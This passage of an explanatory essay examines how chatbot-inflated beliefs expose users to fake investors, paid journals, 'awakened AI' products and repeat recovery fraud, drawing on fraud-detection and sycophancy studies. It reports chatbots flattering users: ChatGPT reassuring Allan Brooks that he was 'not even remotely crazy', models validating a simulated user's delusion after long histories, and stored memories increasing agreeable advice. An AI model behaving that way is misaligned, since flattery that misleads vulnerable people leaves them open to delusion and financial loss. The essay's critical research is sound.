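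The FTC sued one such publisher, OMICS, which ran hundreds of online journals. The agency accused it of misrepresenting its peer review and hiding its fees from authors until after it had accepted their papers. In 2019, a federal judge ordered the company and its owner to pay more than $50 million. The authors were researchers, and the case did not involve chatbots.

Many respected journals charge authors, honest competitions charge for entry, and printing companies sell self-publishing to authors who know what they are buying, so a fee alone does not make a journal or a prize fraudulent. A journal or prize is deceptive when it sells a judgement that nobody has made. If a journal says experts reviewed a paper that no expert read, the author has paid for a false statement about their own work.

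For a person with an inflated belief, that false statement may do more damage than the fee. An author who pays $900 for publication also gets what looks like independent confirmation of the theory, which they can show to a doubtful spouse or cite when they ask relatives for money. None of the chatbot users described earlier is reported to have dealt with such a journal or award, so this route is plausible but undocumented.

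### Paid guidance from "awakened" AI

Users who believe they have a spiritual mission may look for a guide instead of an investor, and a market for them already exists. In *Spiralware*, Pollak, who studies AI-associated delusions, surveys AI products that promise awakening, prophecy or contact with a higher self. The best-known product he covers is The Architect, which the entrepreneur and mystic Robert Edward Grant presented to his roughly 700,000 Instagram followers.

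*Sir Robert Edward Grant and The Architect* (Evans, 2025) dates The Architect's origin to May 2025, when Grant was leading a tour of the Egyptian pyramids and, by his own account, felt an electric shock and fell to the floor. Some described The Architect as a version of ChatGPT customised with Grant's writings, others as a sentient being from a higher dimension that had chosen him. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could use it for free. Grant later moved it to his own platform, and it then became a premium feature of the streaming service Gaia. He also leads paid pilgrimages on which participants consult The Architect through a phone held up among ancient stones.

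The free chatbot persona became a paid product in under 18 months, but this does not show that Grant deceived or exploited anyone. He may believe what he teaches, and his subscribers may enjoy the conversations and think they are worth the price. Pollak describes no follower who lost savings to Grant.

Not all the customers are deluded. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) describes people whose spiritual beliefs about AI show no signs of paranoia or delusion. A subscriber may like asking a chatbot about past lives without believing they have been chosen for anything.

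Some products supply the inflated belief directly. In January 2026, the website for Starseed Oracle said that readers were probably souls from another star system, born on Earth to help humanity awaken. It also said that contradictory answers were a sign the oracle was working, and that the user may have reached a higher level of growth. A customer who accepts these claims believes they have a mission and has no way to discover that the advice is worthless. Pollak worries most about apps that speak as the user's own higher self, because people can dismiss a guru's advice as someone else's opinion but may find it harder to dismiss advice that seems to come from themselves.

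Other developers are more careful. The app Ask The Goddess tells users its answers are symbolic and do not predict or guarantee anything. Pollak thinks many of these products may be harmless. His evidence is mainly product pages, clinical anecdotes and press reports, and he notes that nobody yet has a systematic picture of what happens to their users.

Outsiders can't observe a seller's sincerity, so they have to look at what the seller says and does. The table applies the same test to all four kinds of offer.

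| Offer | Sincere or merely poor value | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A real investor overestimates the idea and loses money too | The investor has no money to invest and wants a fee |
| Invention promotion | The firm does the work, but the product never sells | The firm invents its reviewers or its successes |
| Publication or award | The buyer knows that payment secures the result | The seller claims that experts made a judgement |
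| Spiritual guidance | The guide believes the teaching and states the price | The guide fakes revelations to obtain payment |

Exploitation can also occur without fraud. A guide who believes in the revelations and wants a follower's money may encourage her to sell her house for a mission he knows is only her fantasy.

### How an inflated belief weakens ordinary checks

The founders and inventors in these cases lost money without any known encouragement from a chatbot, so ordinary persuasion can be effective by itself. Psychologists have found that people comply more readily with apparent authorities, offers that will soon expire, and large requests that follow smaller ones. The fake investors used famous surnames and a tax deadline. World Patent Marketing used Harvard's name and sold customers a report before selling them a package at many times the price. An inflated belief could make such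 methods more effective by weakening the checks that usually interrupt them, although no experiment has tested this.

An unexpected offer of $2 million would make most people wonder why a stranger had picked them, but the woman with the battery already thinks she was picked because her design is important. Suppose that 999 fraudsters write unprompted to people with untested designs for every genuine investor who does. Someone who knew this would give the offer a 0.1% chance of being real. If she thinks her battery is so important that genuine investors must be as eager as fraudsters to contact her, she will read the same message and put the chance at 50%.

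Exploiters also target the same weakness by pretending to be selective. World Patent Marketing told customers that it rejected most ideas, which made being accepted seem like an achievement. Someone who already thinks their talent has gone unrecognised may find this easier to believe than someone who submitted an idea on a whim.

When the stranger asks for money, the woman has to decide whether to pay. On a simple calculation, a $4,000 fee for a promised $2 million looks worth paying if the offer has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being genuine. If she thinks the investment will unlock a billion dollars, a chance above 4 in a million is enough. She can therefore have serious doubts about the investor and still pay, and those doubts protect her less as the reward she imagines grows.

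A better check would be to ask why an investor with millions needs a few thousand first, because that question doesn't depend on the value of the battery. The FTC similarly advises walking away from promotion firms that are enthusiastic about an idea but want a large fee in advance. But a skilled fraudster prepares an explanation. The supposed investor in the AI start-up said that the reserve would come out of his own money and that the deposit would only prove the company could meet the rules. He also accepted $50,000 after asking for $400,000, which may have made the smaller sum feel like a concession.

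After the first payment, delays should raise new doubts. World Patent Marketing often answered customers' questions about their applications with optimistic news or marketing materials. A user whose chatbot has explained every failed test as a necessary phase may accept such answers easily because they are used to similar explanations.

A customer's last check is to ask someone else, and World Patent Marketing made this difficult. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that the company told the patent agent who filed its customers' applications not to speak or write to them, and that it generally withheld her contact details. The FTC also accused the company of using threats and gag clauses to suppress complaints. These measures kept customers from talking to a person who knew how their applications were going and from learning what had happened to people who had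 already paid.

The woman with the battery may keep the offer secret, or dismiss her brother's doubts about it, even if the exploiter makes no such effort. A confidentiality agreement, which honest investors also use, would give her another reason to keep quiet.

Consulting advisers also fails to protect people who ask them the wrong question. The AI start-up's chief executive involved a law firm and Veidlinger, an investor who knew about cryptocurrency. The lawyers drafted the contract, and Veidlinger set up the deposit. He found one of the supposed investor's demands confusing, but went along because the chief executive was afraid of losing the deal. Each adviser worked on part of the transaction, and apparently none was responsible for checking whether the supposed investor was real.

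An official warning would not have reached them in time. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, relayed Luxembourg's alert about the fake firm on 9 September, more than two weeks after the theft (*Tesalia Asset Management*, 2024).

Cindy Gallop made some basic checks on her own supposed investor, then took her suspicions to a financial-crime specialist, who helped her confirm that he was a fraud. She could investigate who he was without settling whether her business deserved £10 million. The woman could likewise check the man who wants $4,000 without giving up her belief in the battery. She would learn nothing about him from an engineer's opinion of the design, even a favourable one.

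## Whether a chatbot exposes the fraud or vouches for it

Before she pays, the woman with the battery might ask the chatbot that praised her design whether the man who wants $4,000 is genuine. If it told her that real investors do not charge a fee first, it would be a capable guardian. But if it answered that a battery like hers was bound to attract large investments, it would be vouching for a fraud, and she might trust it more than she trusts her brother.

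### When the chatbot recognises the scam

Margaret Loke, a widow in her seventies from San Jose, California, met a man calling himself Ed on Facebook in May 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Saved by ChatGPT*, he sent her affectionate messages every day for months and then introduced her to a cryptocurrency platform. She emptied her retirement account, took out a second mortgage and transferred almost $1 million. The platform showed large profits, but she could not withdraw them, and Ed wanted another $1 million to unfreeze the account. She then asked ChatGPT, which told her that this was a scam and that she should go to the police, which she did.

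The answer came too late to protect her from the first demand, but it did protect her from the second. ChatGPT is not known to have encouraged her faith in Ed, so it probably had no earlier praise to stay consistent with. She had also already begun to doubt him, which is why she asked. A user whose chatbot has explained away every doubt for weeks may never ask.

OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that people make such checks in about 15 million messages a month worldwide. It also cites a poll in which 36% of American adults, but only 16% of older ones, had used AI to help spot a scam. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. Neither estimate measures how often the answers were right, and OpenAI has an interest in a favourable ratio.

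*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) provides the best evidence on the accuracy of chatbots' investment advice. Seven models advised simulated users on twelve investments, six of them fraudulent, in 3,360 conversations. Some users asked neutrally and others were already enthusiastic. No model endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply, whereas people playing the same advisory role endorsed one 13–14% of the time. The users' enthusiasm did not weaken the warnings, which averaged more than 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

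The simulated users then pushed back. Models switched to endorsing an investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations, but some softened their warnings. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points after one round of pressure, and in one conversation it replaced its warning with a checklist for going ahead with the investment. Warnings from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger.

The models may have done well partly because they were less likely to recommend any fund at all. They endorsed legitimate, low-risk funds only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisers. Many of the frauds were also blatant, such as a fund promising 40% a year with no volatility.

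Real messages can be harder to judge. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, had nine models sort 2,742 of them into "scam", "clean" and "uncertain". The best model scored 65%, while answering "scam" every time would have scored 47%. Some errors may be forgivable, because the "uncertain" messages were ones that experts could not classify without more information, such as the sender's address. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also old. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models detected scam scenarios with 97% and 87% accuracy, but still missed some scams.

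A fake investor may not ask for anything suspicious for weeks. *PreScam* (2026), which draws on 11,573 real conversational scams, found that models noticed some cues but struggled to follow how the risk escalated. The woman would therefore probably get a better answer by describing the whole offer, including the fee, than by pasting in the stranger's first friendly message.

### More than 50 reality checks

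Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, asked ChatGPT more than 50 times for its honest opinion of his ideas, according to Futurism's summary of a New York Times report. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes several other checks. A week into the conversation, Brooks asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-play that existed only between the two of them. It assured him that the discovery was real. When his brother warned him that he was having delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT told Brooks at length why he was not, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

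Gemini changed Brooks's mind only on the second attempt. The first time, Brooks asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if his theory were viable. ChatGPT wholeheartedly agreed with this conditional praise, and Brooks was briefly comforted. On 24 May 2025, he opened a new Gemini chat and asked more neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini said the chance that it was real was close to zero and suggested that the other AI was mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks spent the next half hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false and apologised.

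The wording and the conversation had both changed between the two attempts, so the case does not show which change made the difference. By then, dozens of experts had also ignored him, which may have made him more willing to believe bad news.

### How old conversations affect new answers

Suppose the woman asks about the investor at the end of a three-week conversation. The chatbot's model bases its reply on her question and as much of the earlier conversation as fits in its context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. The original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, so early praise soon dropped out. Some newer models can process more than a million tokens (words or parts of words), enough for weeks of conversation.

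The model then adapts its reply to the patterns in that text, which researchers call in-context learning. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that a conversation shapes later replies more strongly the longer it runs in one direction. If 200 earlier replies treated the battery as a breakthrough, the model has 200 examples of how to answer this user. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's delusional replies tended to be followed by more of them.

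Her question may also assume that her new architecture has merit, for example if she asks whether the investor who wants to fund it is genuine. A chatbot that accepts this assumption may raise fewer objections to an unsolicited $2 million offer. The same model might recognise the fraud immediately from a bare description of the offer. This last point is an inference from how the models work.

Conclusions from an old conversation may carry over into a new chat. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store facts about a user and typically insert them as text at the start of each new conversation. A stored note might read, "The user has invented a revolutionary battery and is looking for funding." *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that such a note can influence an answer even when the new question does not mention the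 note's subject.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with real conversation histories. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, and several models then gave advice on personal dilemmas with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

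Pulipaka and colleagues report a far higher figure. Across 18 models, stored beliefs distorted the answers in a median of 97% of the sycophancy test cases. But they had searched for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

### The same delusional history in five models

Models differ greatly in how they respond to a long delusional conversation. Nicholls and colleagues created one by playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation and that he can edit it. They gave five models the same messages from Lee with no history, after 50 turns and after all 116. Raters who did not know which model wrote a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and for safety, such as challenging the delusion or suggesting outside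 help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12; safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
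| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns and stayed high |

The conversation history made GPT-4o and Gemini more dangerous, but it gave Claude and GPT-5.2 more evidence that Lee was unwell. They often admitted that earlier replies had been wrong, then directed him to other people. Claude still made mistakes. After the full history, it told Lee that his awakening was real while warning him not to recruit followers.

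Gemini often did something similar, accepting the delusion but using its logic to argue against a harmful act. If a chatbot responded to the investor's offer this way, it might advise the woman to negotiate the $4,000 down because a battery that valuable should get her better terms. The advice would sound cautious, but she would still be paying a fraudster.

Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, on real users' chat histories and found a less encouraging pattern. Each additional 100 messages of earlier conversation raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about the same amount. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. The two studies used different histories and scoring, so they do not show that OpenAI's models became worse between versions.

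Nicholls and colleagues mostly collected one reply per situation, and the only history they used concerned a simulation rather than an invention. They tested the models through the interface for software developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared that interface with the ordinary chat interface in 56 conversations and found large differences. The scores may therefore not predict what a user of the app would see.

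### The case nobody has tested

No published study appears to have asked a chatbot to judge an investor's offer after it had praised the invention. Powdthavee tested chatbots on fraud but gave them no flattering history, and the delusional history used by Nicholls and colleagues did not involve fraud. Powdthavee's result may depend on the lack of earlier praise, because the models had usually warned the user in their first reply and staying consistent meant warning again. After weeks of praising the invention, staying consistent could instead lead a chatbot to endorse the investor's offer.

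An experiment could test this by giving each model the same offer of $2 million for a $4,000 fee under four conditions:

- no earlier conversation
- a long, sober conversation about the battery
- an equally long conversation that praises it
- a new chat with only a stored note about the "breakthrough"

If warnings weakened only after the praise, the praise would be the cause. If they weakened equally after the sober conversation, length or familiarity with the project would be a better explanation. The fourth condition would show whether memory also weakens warnings in a new chat.

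Each model should also judge a genuine offer, because a model that calls everything a scam would otherwise get a perfect score. Raters who cannot see the history would record whether the reply identified the fee as a warning sign, advised checking the investor's identity, or helped the user pay. If 5% of replies failed to warn the user when there was no history and 15% failed to after the praise, the researchers would need about 140 replies in each of those conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should spread these replies over many inventions, since replies to the same history are likely to be similar.

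The researchers could write the histories themselves, so the experiment would not expose any vulnerable person to a fraudster. It would show whether the chatbot gives the warning, but not whether a believer would listen.

### Asking a second model in a new chat

Until someone runs that experiment, asking a different company's chatbot in a new conversation is a sensible precaution. It takes little effort, and the new conversation doesn't contain the earlier praise. Doing this helped Brooks, although his first exchange with Gemini shows that a new chatbot can still respond badly to a leading question.

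The woman could switch off the chatbot's memory and ask about the transaction as if it concerned someone else. Jain and colleagues cite research in which models agreed more often with beliefs stated in the first person. The woman might write that a stranger has offered to invest $2 million in an untested design but wants $4,000 first for legal paperwork, and ask what could explain this. She should also leave out her own valuation of the battery.

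A new conversation also discards information that might have alerted a safer model. Claude and GPT-5.2 were more protective after seeing Lee's decline than after seeing a single message. A fresh chatbot might judge the offer correctly without noticing that the woman has stopped sleeping or given up her job. Some models are unreliable even with no history, as Grok was when it confirmed Lee's special powers and advised him on recruiting followers.

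The second opinion may not be independent either, because companies train their models on similar text and in similar ways. If the second chatbot disagrees with the first, the user may take its answer back to the first for a rebuttal, as Brooks did, or keep trying chatbots until one approves. A second opinion also can't help someone who has no doubts and never asks for one.

Reassurance from even a good chatbot has limited value, because a chatbot that reads only the woman's description cannot tell whether the man has $2 million. Suppose it flags 90% of fraudulent offers and clears 80% of genuine ones. If 999 fraudsters write to inventors like her for every genuine investor, it will clear about 125 fraudulent offers for every genuine one, so more than 99% of the offers it clears will be fraudulent. She should stop if it warns her, but she should give an all-clear almost no weight until she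 has confirmed through an independent source who the investor is.

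## Why fraud victims are targeted again

Suppose the woman with the battery pays the $4,000 and the investor disappears. A month later, a stranger emails her saying he can trace her money for a $900 fee. He may have bought her name on a list of people who have paid before. Or he may have seen the announcement that attracted the investor, in which case he would have written to her even if she had never paid anyone.

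### Flag and boost

Research on repeat victimisation began with crimes other than fraud. Tseloni explains in *Theory development and crime prevention insights from the NCVS* that the American national crime survey has counted both crimes and victims since the 1970s. It found more crimes than victims, so some people must have been victimised more than once. Studies by Reiss in 1980 and Sparks in 1981 examined this small group. Criminologists now often reserve "repeat victimisation" for crimes of the same type, but the broader sense, which includes different types of crime, is more useful here because the same person may attract both a fake investor and a fake recovery agent.

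Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, describe two explanations for why victims are targeted again. The first is that lasting traits or circumstances make some people likelier targets, and a crime only reveals a risk that already existed. The second is that the crime itself raises the risk of another. A burglar who has been inside a house knows its layout and may come back to steal the television that replaced the stolen one. Cambridgeshire Insight (2019), a local research service, cites a study in which more than half of burglars said they had burgled the same property at least twice.

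The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they can produce almost the same figures. In a group of 1,000 people, 900 might have a 2% chance of being defrauded in any year and 100 a 20% chance. In the first year, fraudsters deceive about 18 of the 900 and 20 of the 100. If being defrauded doesn't change anyone's risk, about 4.4 of these 38 victims, or 11.5%, are defrauded again the next year, compared with 3.5% of the people who weren't defrauded in the first. Past victims are more than three times as likely to be defrauded because a larger share of them were at high risk from the start.

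Now imagine 1,000 people who all start with a 3.8% risk, which rises to 11.5% for anyone who is defrauded once. Surveys of the two populations would look much alike, but the best time to help would be different. In the first, someone could protect the 100 before anyone defrauded them. In the second, nobody stands out until after a first fraud, and help has to come soon afterwards.

To separate the explanations, Tseloni and Pease adjusted for people's traits and tested whether past victimisation still predicted future victimisation, using three rounds of interviews from the 1994 American survey. Measured differences between people explained part of the repetition. Members of the same household also had similar risks, which suggests that unmeasured differences mattered too. Past victimisation still predicted later victimisation after the researchers allowed for both, so they concluded that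 boost explained some of the repetition. Their study covered personal crime in general, so it is only weak evidence about fraud in particular.

The timing of repeat burglaries also suggests that one burglary makes another more likely. Johnson (2008), in *Repeat burglary victimisation*, simulated burglaries in the English county of Merseyside and compared them with 50,691 recorded burglaries. When some homes had a permanently higher risk than others, the simulated burglaries concentrated on those homes, as real ones do. But the simulation reproduced the timing of repeat burglaries only if each burglary also raised the home's later risk.

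This test may fail for inflated beliefs because they are not permanent. Suppose a user's monthly risk of fraud is 5% during four months of belief and 0.2% afterwards. The belief would then be a temporary flag, and a second fraud would tend to follow soon after the first, as the boost explanation predicts, even if the first did not make the second more likely.

### What the fraudsters' own records show

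Many fraud victims never tell anyone, and some never realise they were defrauded, so they are missing from police records and often from surveys. But fraudsters have a commercial reason to record everyone who pays. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2024) used fraudsters' records to study 1.33 million Americans who had paid mail scams over 20 years.

The US Postal Inspection Service seized records from four businesses. Two sold fake psychic readings, and two told people they had won a prize but had to pay to claim it. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers linked names, addresses and birth dates across the four databases. The linked records covered 1.38 million people, who had made almost 12 million payments.

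| Payments per person | Share of victims | Average total loss | Share of the fraudsters' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | $22 | 3% |
| 2 to 20 | 53% | About $160 | 35% |
| More than 20 | 9% | $1,771 | 62% |

(The middle row is calculated from the other two and the totals.)

The people in the last row paid an average of 59 times each. They lost so much because they paid so often. The size of each payment hardly grew. In the prize scams, the first payment averaged $24, and payments after the twentieth averaged $25. In the psychic scams, the average rose from $20 to $32 with the second payment and only slightly after that.

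In *Using Scammers' Data*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025) use the same records to argue for intervening early. As a rough estimate, the 1.38 million first payments, which averaged a little over $20, came to about $30 million of the $347 million total. If every victim had stopped after the first payment, the fraudsters would have lost about nine-tenths of their income.

Victims also appeared to pay faster as time went on. The second payment came an average of 201 days after the first, but payments after the twentieth were only 20 days apart. This pattern fits a boost, in which each payment brings on the next one sooner, but it could also arise if no one's behavior changed. Suppose 80 of 100 victims wait 245 days before paying again and then stop, while the other 20 pay every 20 days for years. The first gap averages 200 days, but the later gaps average 20 because only the frequent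 payers are left.

Age made a modest difference. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s, and victims aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. People in their 60s and 70s had higher odds of falling for several scams than people in their 50s, but people over 80 had lower odds. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) cautions that the databases list payments but not unanswered letters. Older people may have paid more often partly because they received more letters.

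The younger victims' lower rate is mildly reassuring for chatbot users, who are mostly younger than the people in these databases. The mail studies show how concentrated repeat losses can be, but they are a poor guide to how often a person would pay a second fake investor. Someone can gamble $24 on a prize every month, while a $4,000 payment may use up their savings the first time.

### What British police reports add

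Police data suggest a much lower rate of repetition. In *Patterns of online repeat victimisation and implications for crime prevention*, Correia linked 10,001 reports of fraud and computer misuse that people in Wales made over two years. Only 350 people, about 4% of victims, had reported more than once.

Most of the gap between this 4% and the 62% in the mail databases probably comes from frauds that victims don't report to the police. Correia cites an estimate that only 8% are reported. If someone suffers two frauds and has an independent 8% chance of reporting each, the police will learn of both in fewer than 1 case in 150. British recording rules hide more repeats. If the woman pays the same man the $4,000 and then a false customs charge, and reports both together, the police record one crime.

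People who reported again usually did so quickly, with a median gap of 12 days, or 40 days if same-day repeats are excluded. The repeat was usually of the same type, and 59% of the reports that followed an advance-fee fraud concerned another advance-fee fraud. However, the gaps are measured between reports, so a person who discovers in one week that two investors were fake may report both that week, even if the frauds happened a year apart.

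Action Fraud, then the UK's national centre for reporting fraud, reported in March 2021 that repeat victims who had reported at least one investment fraud lost an average of £84,604, 14 times the average for all fraud victims. Repeat victims of every kind lost an average of £21,121, and more than £373 million in total. LBC's *More than £373m lost to repeat victims of fraud in 2019/20* defines a repeat victim as someone who had made more than one report, the latest of them in the 2019/20 financial year.

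Being defrauded again does not necessarily multiply a person's losses by 14. Repeat victims' totals presumably include at least two losses, and even one investment fraud is expensive. The average loss in 2025 was £25,612, according to Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*. Action Fraud also classed recovery fraud as a type of investment fraud, so a person who lost £500 to a parcel scam and then paid a fake recovery agent may have entered the high-loss group because of the second payment. More than half of that group had reported a recovery fraud.

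The same data suggest that people who first lost money to an advance-fee fraud, as the woman did, were more likely to fall for an investment fraud later. Warning her only about fees for promised investments could leave her open to someone selling shares in a fake battery fund.

Researchers can also compare single and repeat victims directly, as Snyder and Golladay (2024) do for financial fraud in *It happened again*. With any such comparison, it is hard to tell whether a difference between the groups came before the repeated fraud or resulted from it. Langton, Preble and colleagues surveyed some of the mail-fraud victims and found that long-term repeat victims lacked companionship more often than new ones. They point out that loneliness may lead people to keep paying, which would make it a flag, or that years of fraud may leave people isolated, which could be part of a boost.

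### How the first loss can lead to the second

Some boosts are easier to establish because the fraudsters' behaviour is known. Mail fraudsters put people who pay on "suckers lists", which they sell, rent and trade with one another. In interviews for the same study, one victim recalled ignoring one or two letters, after which the sender stopped writing. Another person collected a parent's mail for a few months and answered none of the scam letters, and those letters stopped too. The researchers interviewed only five people, but these accounts are consistent with fraudsters concentrating their mail on people who pay.

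A fraudster who knows about an earlier loss can offer to reverse it. According to Action Fraud, recovery fraudsters pose as a bank, a police force, a solicitor or a specialist firm. They know about the case, often because they committed the first fraud or bought the victim's details from whoever did. They charge a fee, then ask for more. If the victim suggests deducting the fees from the recovered money, they may answer that a court controls the money and can only pay it out directly. The fake investor in the AI start-up gave a similar explanation when he cited Swiss rules.

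Victims can also find the second fraudster themselves. AARP's *Double Scam* describes Josh Kern, a novelist in Colorado who put more than $100,000 into a fake cryptocurrency site on the advice of an online girlfriend. When the site froze his account, he reported it to the FBI and other agencies, then searched online for help. He found a company that charged nothing upfront and promised to take a share of whatever it recovered. This seemed legitimate to him, and he had no money for a fee.

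The company soon told him that it had recovered his cryptocurrency but that he needed to put in $35,000 to release it. He borrowed the money from his retired parents, and it vanished. The company called this an error and asked for a transaction fee of about $3,000. His brother told him it was a scam but lent him the money, and later lent him more when the company said it had miscalculated.

Kern's case shows that a victim with no savings left can still be worth targeting if relatives will lend him money. Debt can also keep a victim hoping. Each loan gave Kern another reason to believe the company was real. By the end, he no longer expected to recover everything and wanted only enough to repay his parents and brother.

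Shame makes it less likely that anyone will intervene. Kern hid the fraud from most people until a friend directed him to a support organisation. When mail-fraud victims were asked whether they had discussed the experience with anyone, most of those who answered said they had not. In the interviews, victims gave embarrassment as one reason, but some had kept quiet so that no one would talk them out of paying.

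### When doubt does not end the payments

The last of those reasons suggests that some victims have doubts and pay anyway. *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (Linderman, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Jean Booth, who gave more than $90,000 to a man she met on a dating site. He called himself Donnie and said he was a soldier overseas. Friends and relatives warned her from early on. She found his photographs on another couple's social media pages. She then visited an address he had given her and met Elizabeth, who also believed she was in a relationship with him.

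Booth reported Donnie to the police and joined a support group for victims of romance scams, but she kept texting him goodnight and later sent him more money. By April 2025 she had stopped looking for somewhere to live because he had promised her a home, so admitting that he was a fake would have meant accepting that she was about to be homeless. Someone who has resigned from a job to develop an invention may be in a similar position, because each sacrifice they make for the belief gives them more to lose by abandoning it.

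After Donnie withdrew, Booth told off other men who wrote to her. One of them admitted to being a Nigerian posing as an Englishman, and she began exchanging messages with him every day. He said he would never ask her for money, then asked for help to buy shoes for a market stall, and she sent $400. He may really have wanted to sell shoes, but her caution about strangers did not extend to a man who had admitted deceiving her.

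Elizabeth's second encounter was quicker. Within days of meeting Booth, she answered a call from a man who said there was a warrant for her arrest, and she went to buy $700 in gift cards for him. A cashier told her to hang up. It is unclear from Linderman's account whether the caller worked with Donnie, bought her number from him or dialled it at random.

The FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, studied chronic fraud victims with AARP and the research firm Heart+Mind Strategies. Investment Executive's *Why protecting repeat fraud victims is no easy task* summarises their model. In this model, circumstances such as isolation can make a person vulnerable for years, but a fraud also requires a trigger, a motive for responding and the ability to pay. The researchers think the underlying vulnerability is the best target but also the hardest to change, because it varies so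 much between people. Interrupting the trigger or the payment is easier on a large scale.

They also found that chronic victims often don't think of themselves as victims, so they don't look for advice on fraud or pay attention to warnings addressed to victims. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, tested mailings that invited people to become "fraud fighters" and avoided calling them victims. They ran a randomized trial with 2,253 addresses from which someone had recently sent money to a mail scam. Over four months, 23.5% of households that received a series of these mailings paid another scam, compared with 28.6% of those that received nothing.

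The mailings were still arriving during part of those four months, so the benefit may fade. Still, the result shows that lasting traits do not fully determine a victim's future risk, since mailings sent after the first payment changed it. In *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, Langton and DeLiema (2025) advise social workers to be firm about the danger but avoid blaming the person.

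### While the user still believes

When the investor disappears, the woman learns that he was a fraud, but she learns nothing about whether the battery works. She still needs money to develop it, and now has $4,000 less. She may even think the fraud shows that her idea is valuable, because nobody would go to such trouble over a worthless one. Her chatbot could describe the theft as one more obstacle that great inventors face.

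A second exploiter could use this by condemning the first investor, offering a contract that supposedly prevents such frauds, and charging to draw it up. A warning aimed at fraud victims might not reach her, because she would see herself as an inventor who had chosen the wrong backer. The trait that marked her as a target, which criminologists call a flag, would still be there. This sequence is a prediction, and it does not appear in any of the documented chatbot cases.

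Her belief may also survive her own doubts. Allan Brooks suspected his chatbot of sycophancy and carried on, much as Booth suspected Donnie and kept paying. Brooks is not known to have paid anyone, so his case doesn't show that such persistence leads to repeated losses.

### After the belief breaks

Once the woman accepts that her battery is useless, the offer that first worked on her, a path to market, will no longer work. But the money she borrowed no longer looks small next to the fortune she expected. If she owes her brother $30,000, she may now care more about repaying him than she ever cared about becoming rich, and a person who promises to recover her payments would be offering what she most wants.

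Two other offers seem plausible. A coach might promise to help her rebuild her confidence or turn the experience into a book and a speaking career. Someone posing as a lawyer might invite her to join a lawsuit against the chatbot's developer and ask for a filing fee. Both would resemble real options, since Brooks and others have found support through the Human Line Project, and Brooks is suing OpenAI. Kern's experience shows that an offer to take payment only after success is little evidence of honesty, because the person making it can demand money later and call it something else.

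A fraudster could search Reddit for people who describe a crisis with a chatbot, without needing a list of past victims. Etienne Brisson found the Human Line Project's first members this way. The fraudster could learn from a single post what the writer had believed, how much they had lost and whether their family had stopped speaking to them.

| Step | Among ordinary fraud victims | Among users with inflated beliefs |
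|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters trade the names of people who paid | Observed in mail fraud | Predicted |
| A false recovery agent takes a second payment | Observed | Predicted |
| Debt to relatives makes recovery more tempting | Kern's account | Predicted; some users are known to have spent their savings |
| Shame keeps the victim silent | Observed | Observed for the episode itself, but not after a known fraud |
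| The belief continues despite doubts | Observed in Booth's case | Observed, but without payments to a known exploiter |
| False coaches or lawyers approach after the belief breaks | Not reported in these studies | Conjecture |

### Why a painful loss might protect people instead

Disillusionment may instead make people more careful. A user who has discovered that an AI's months of praise were worthless, and then that an investor was a fraud, may distrust anyone who flatters them or asks for money. If so, these users could be safer than people who have never been deceived.

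Some evidence fits this. In the mail databases, 38% of victims paid only once. In the trial, among households that received no mailings, 8 of the 90 with a single known payment paid again within four months, compared with 180 of the 570 with a long history of paying. Action Fraud says that its advocates had helped more than 102,000 victims by 2021 and that only 17 of them later reported another fraud.

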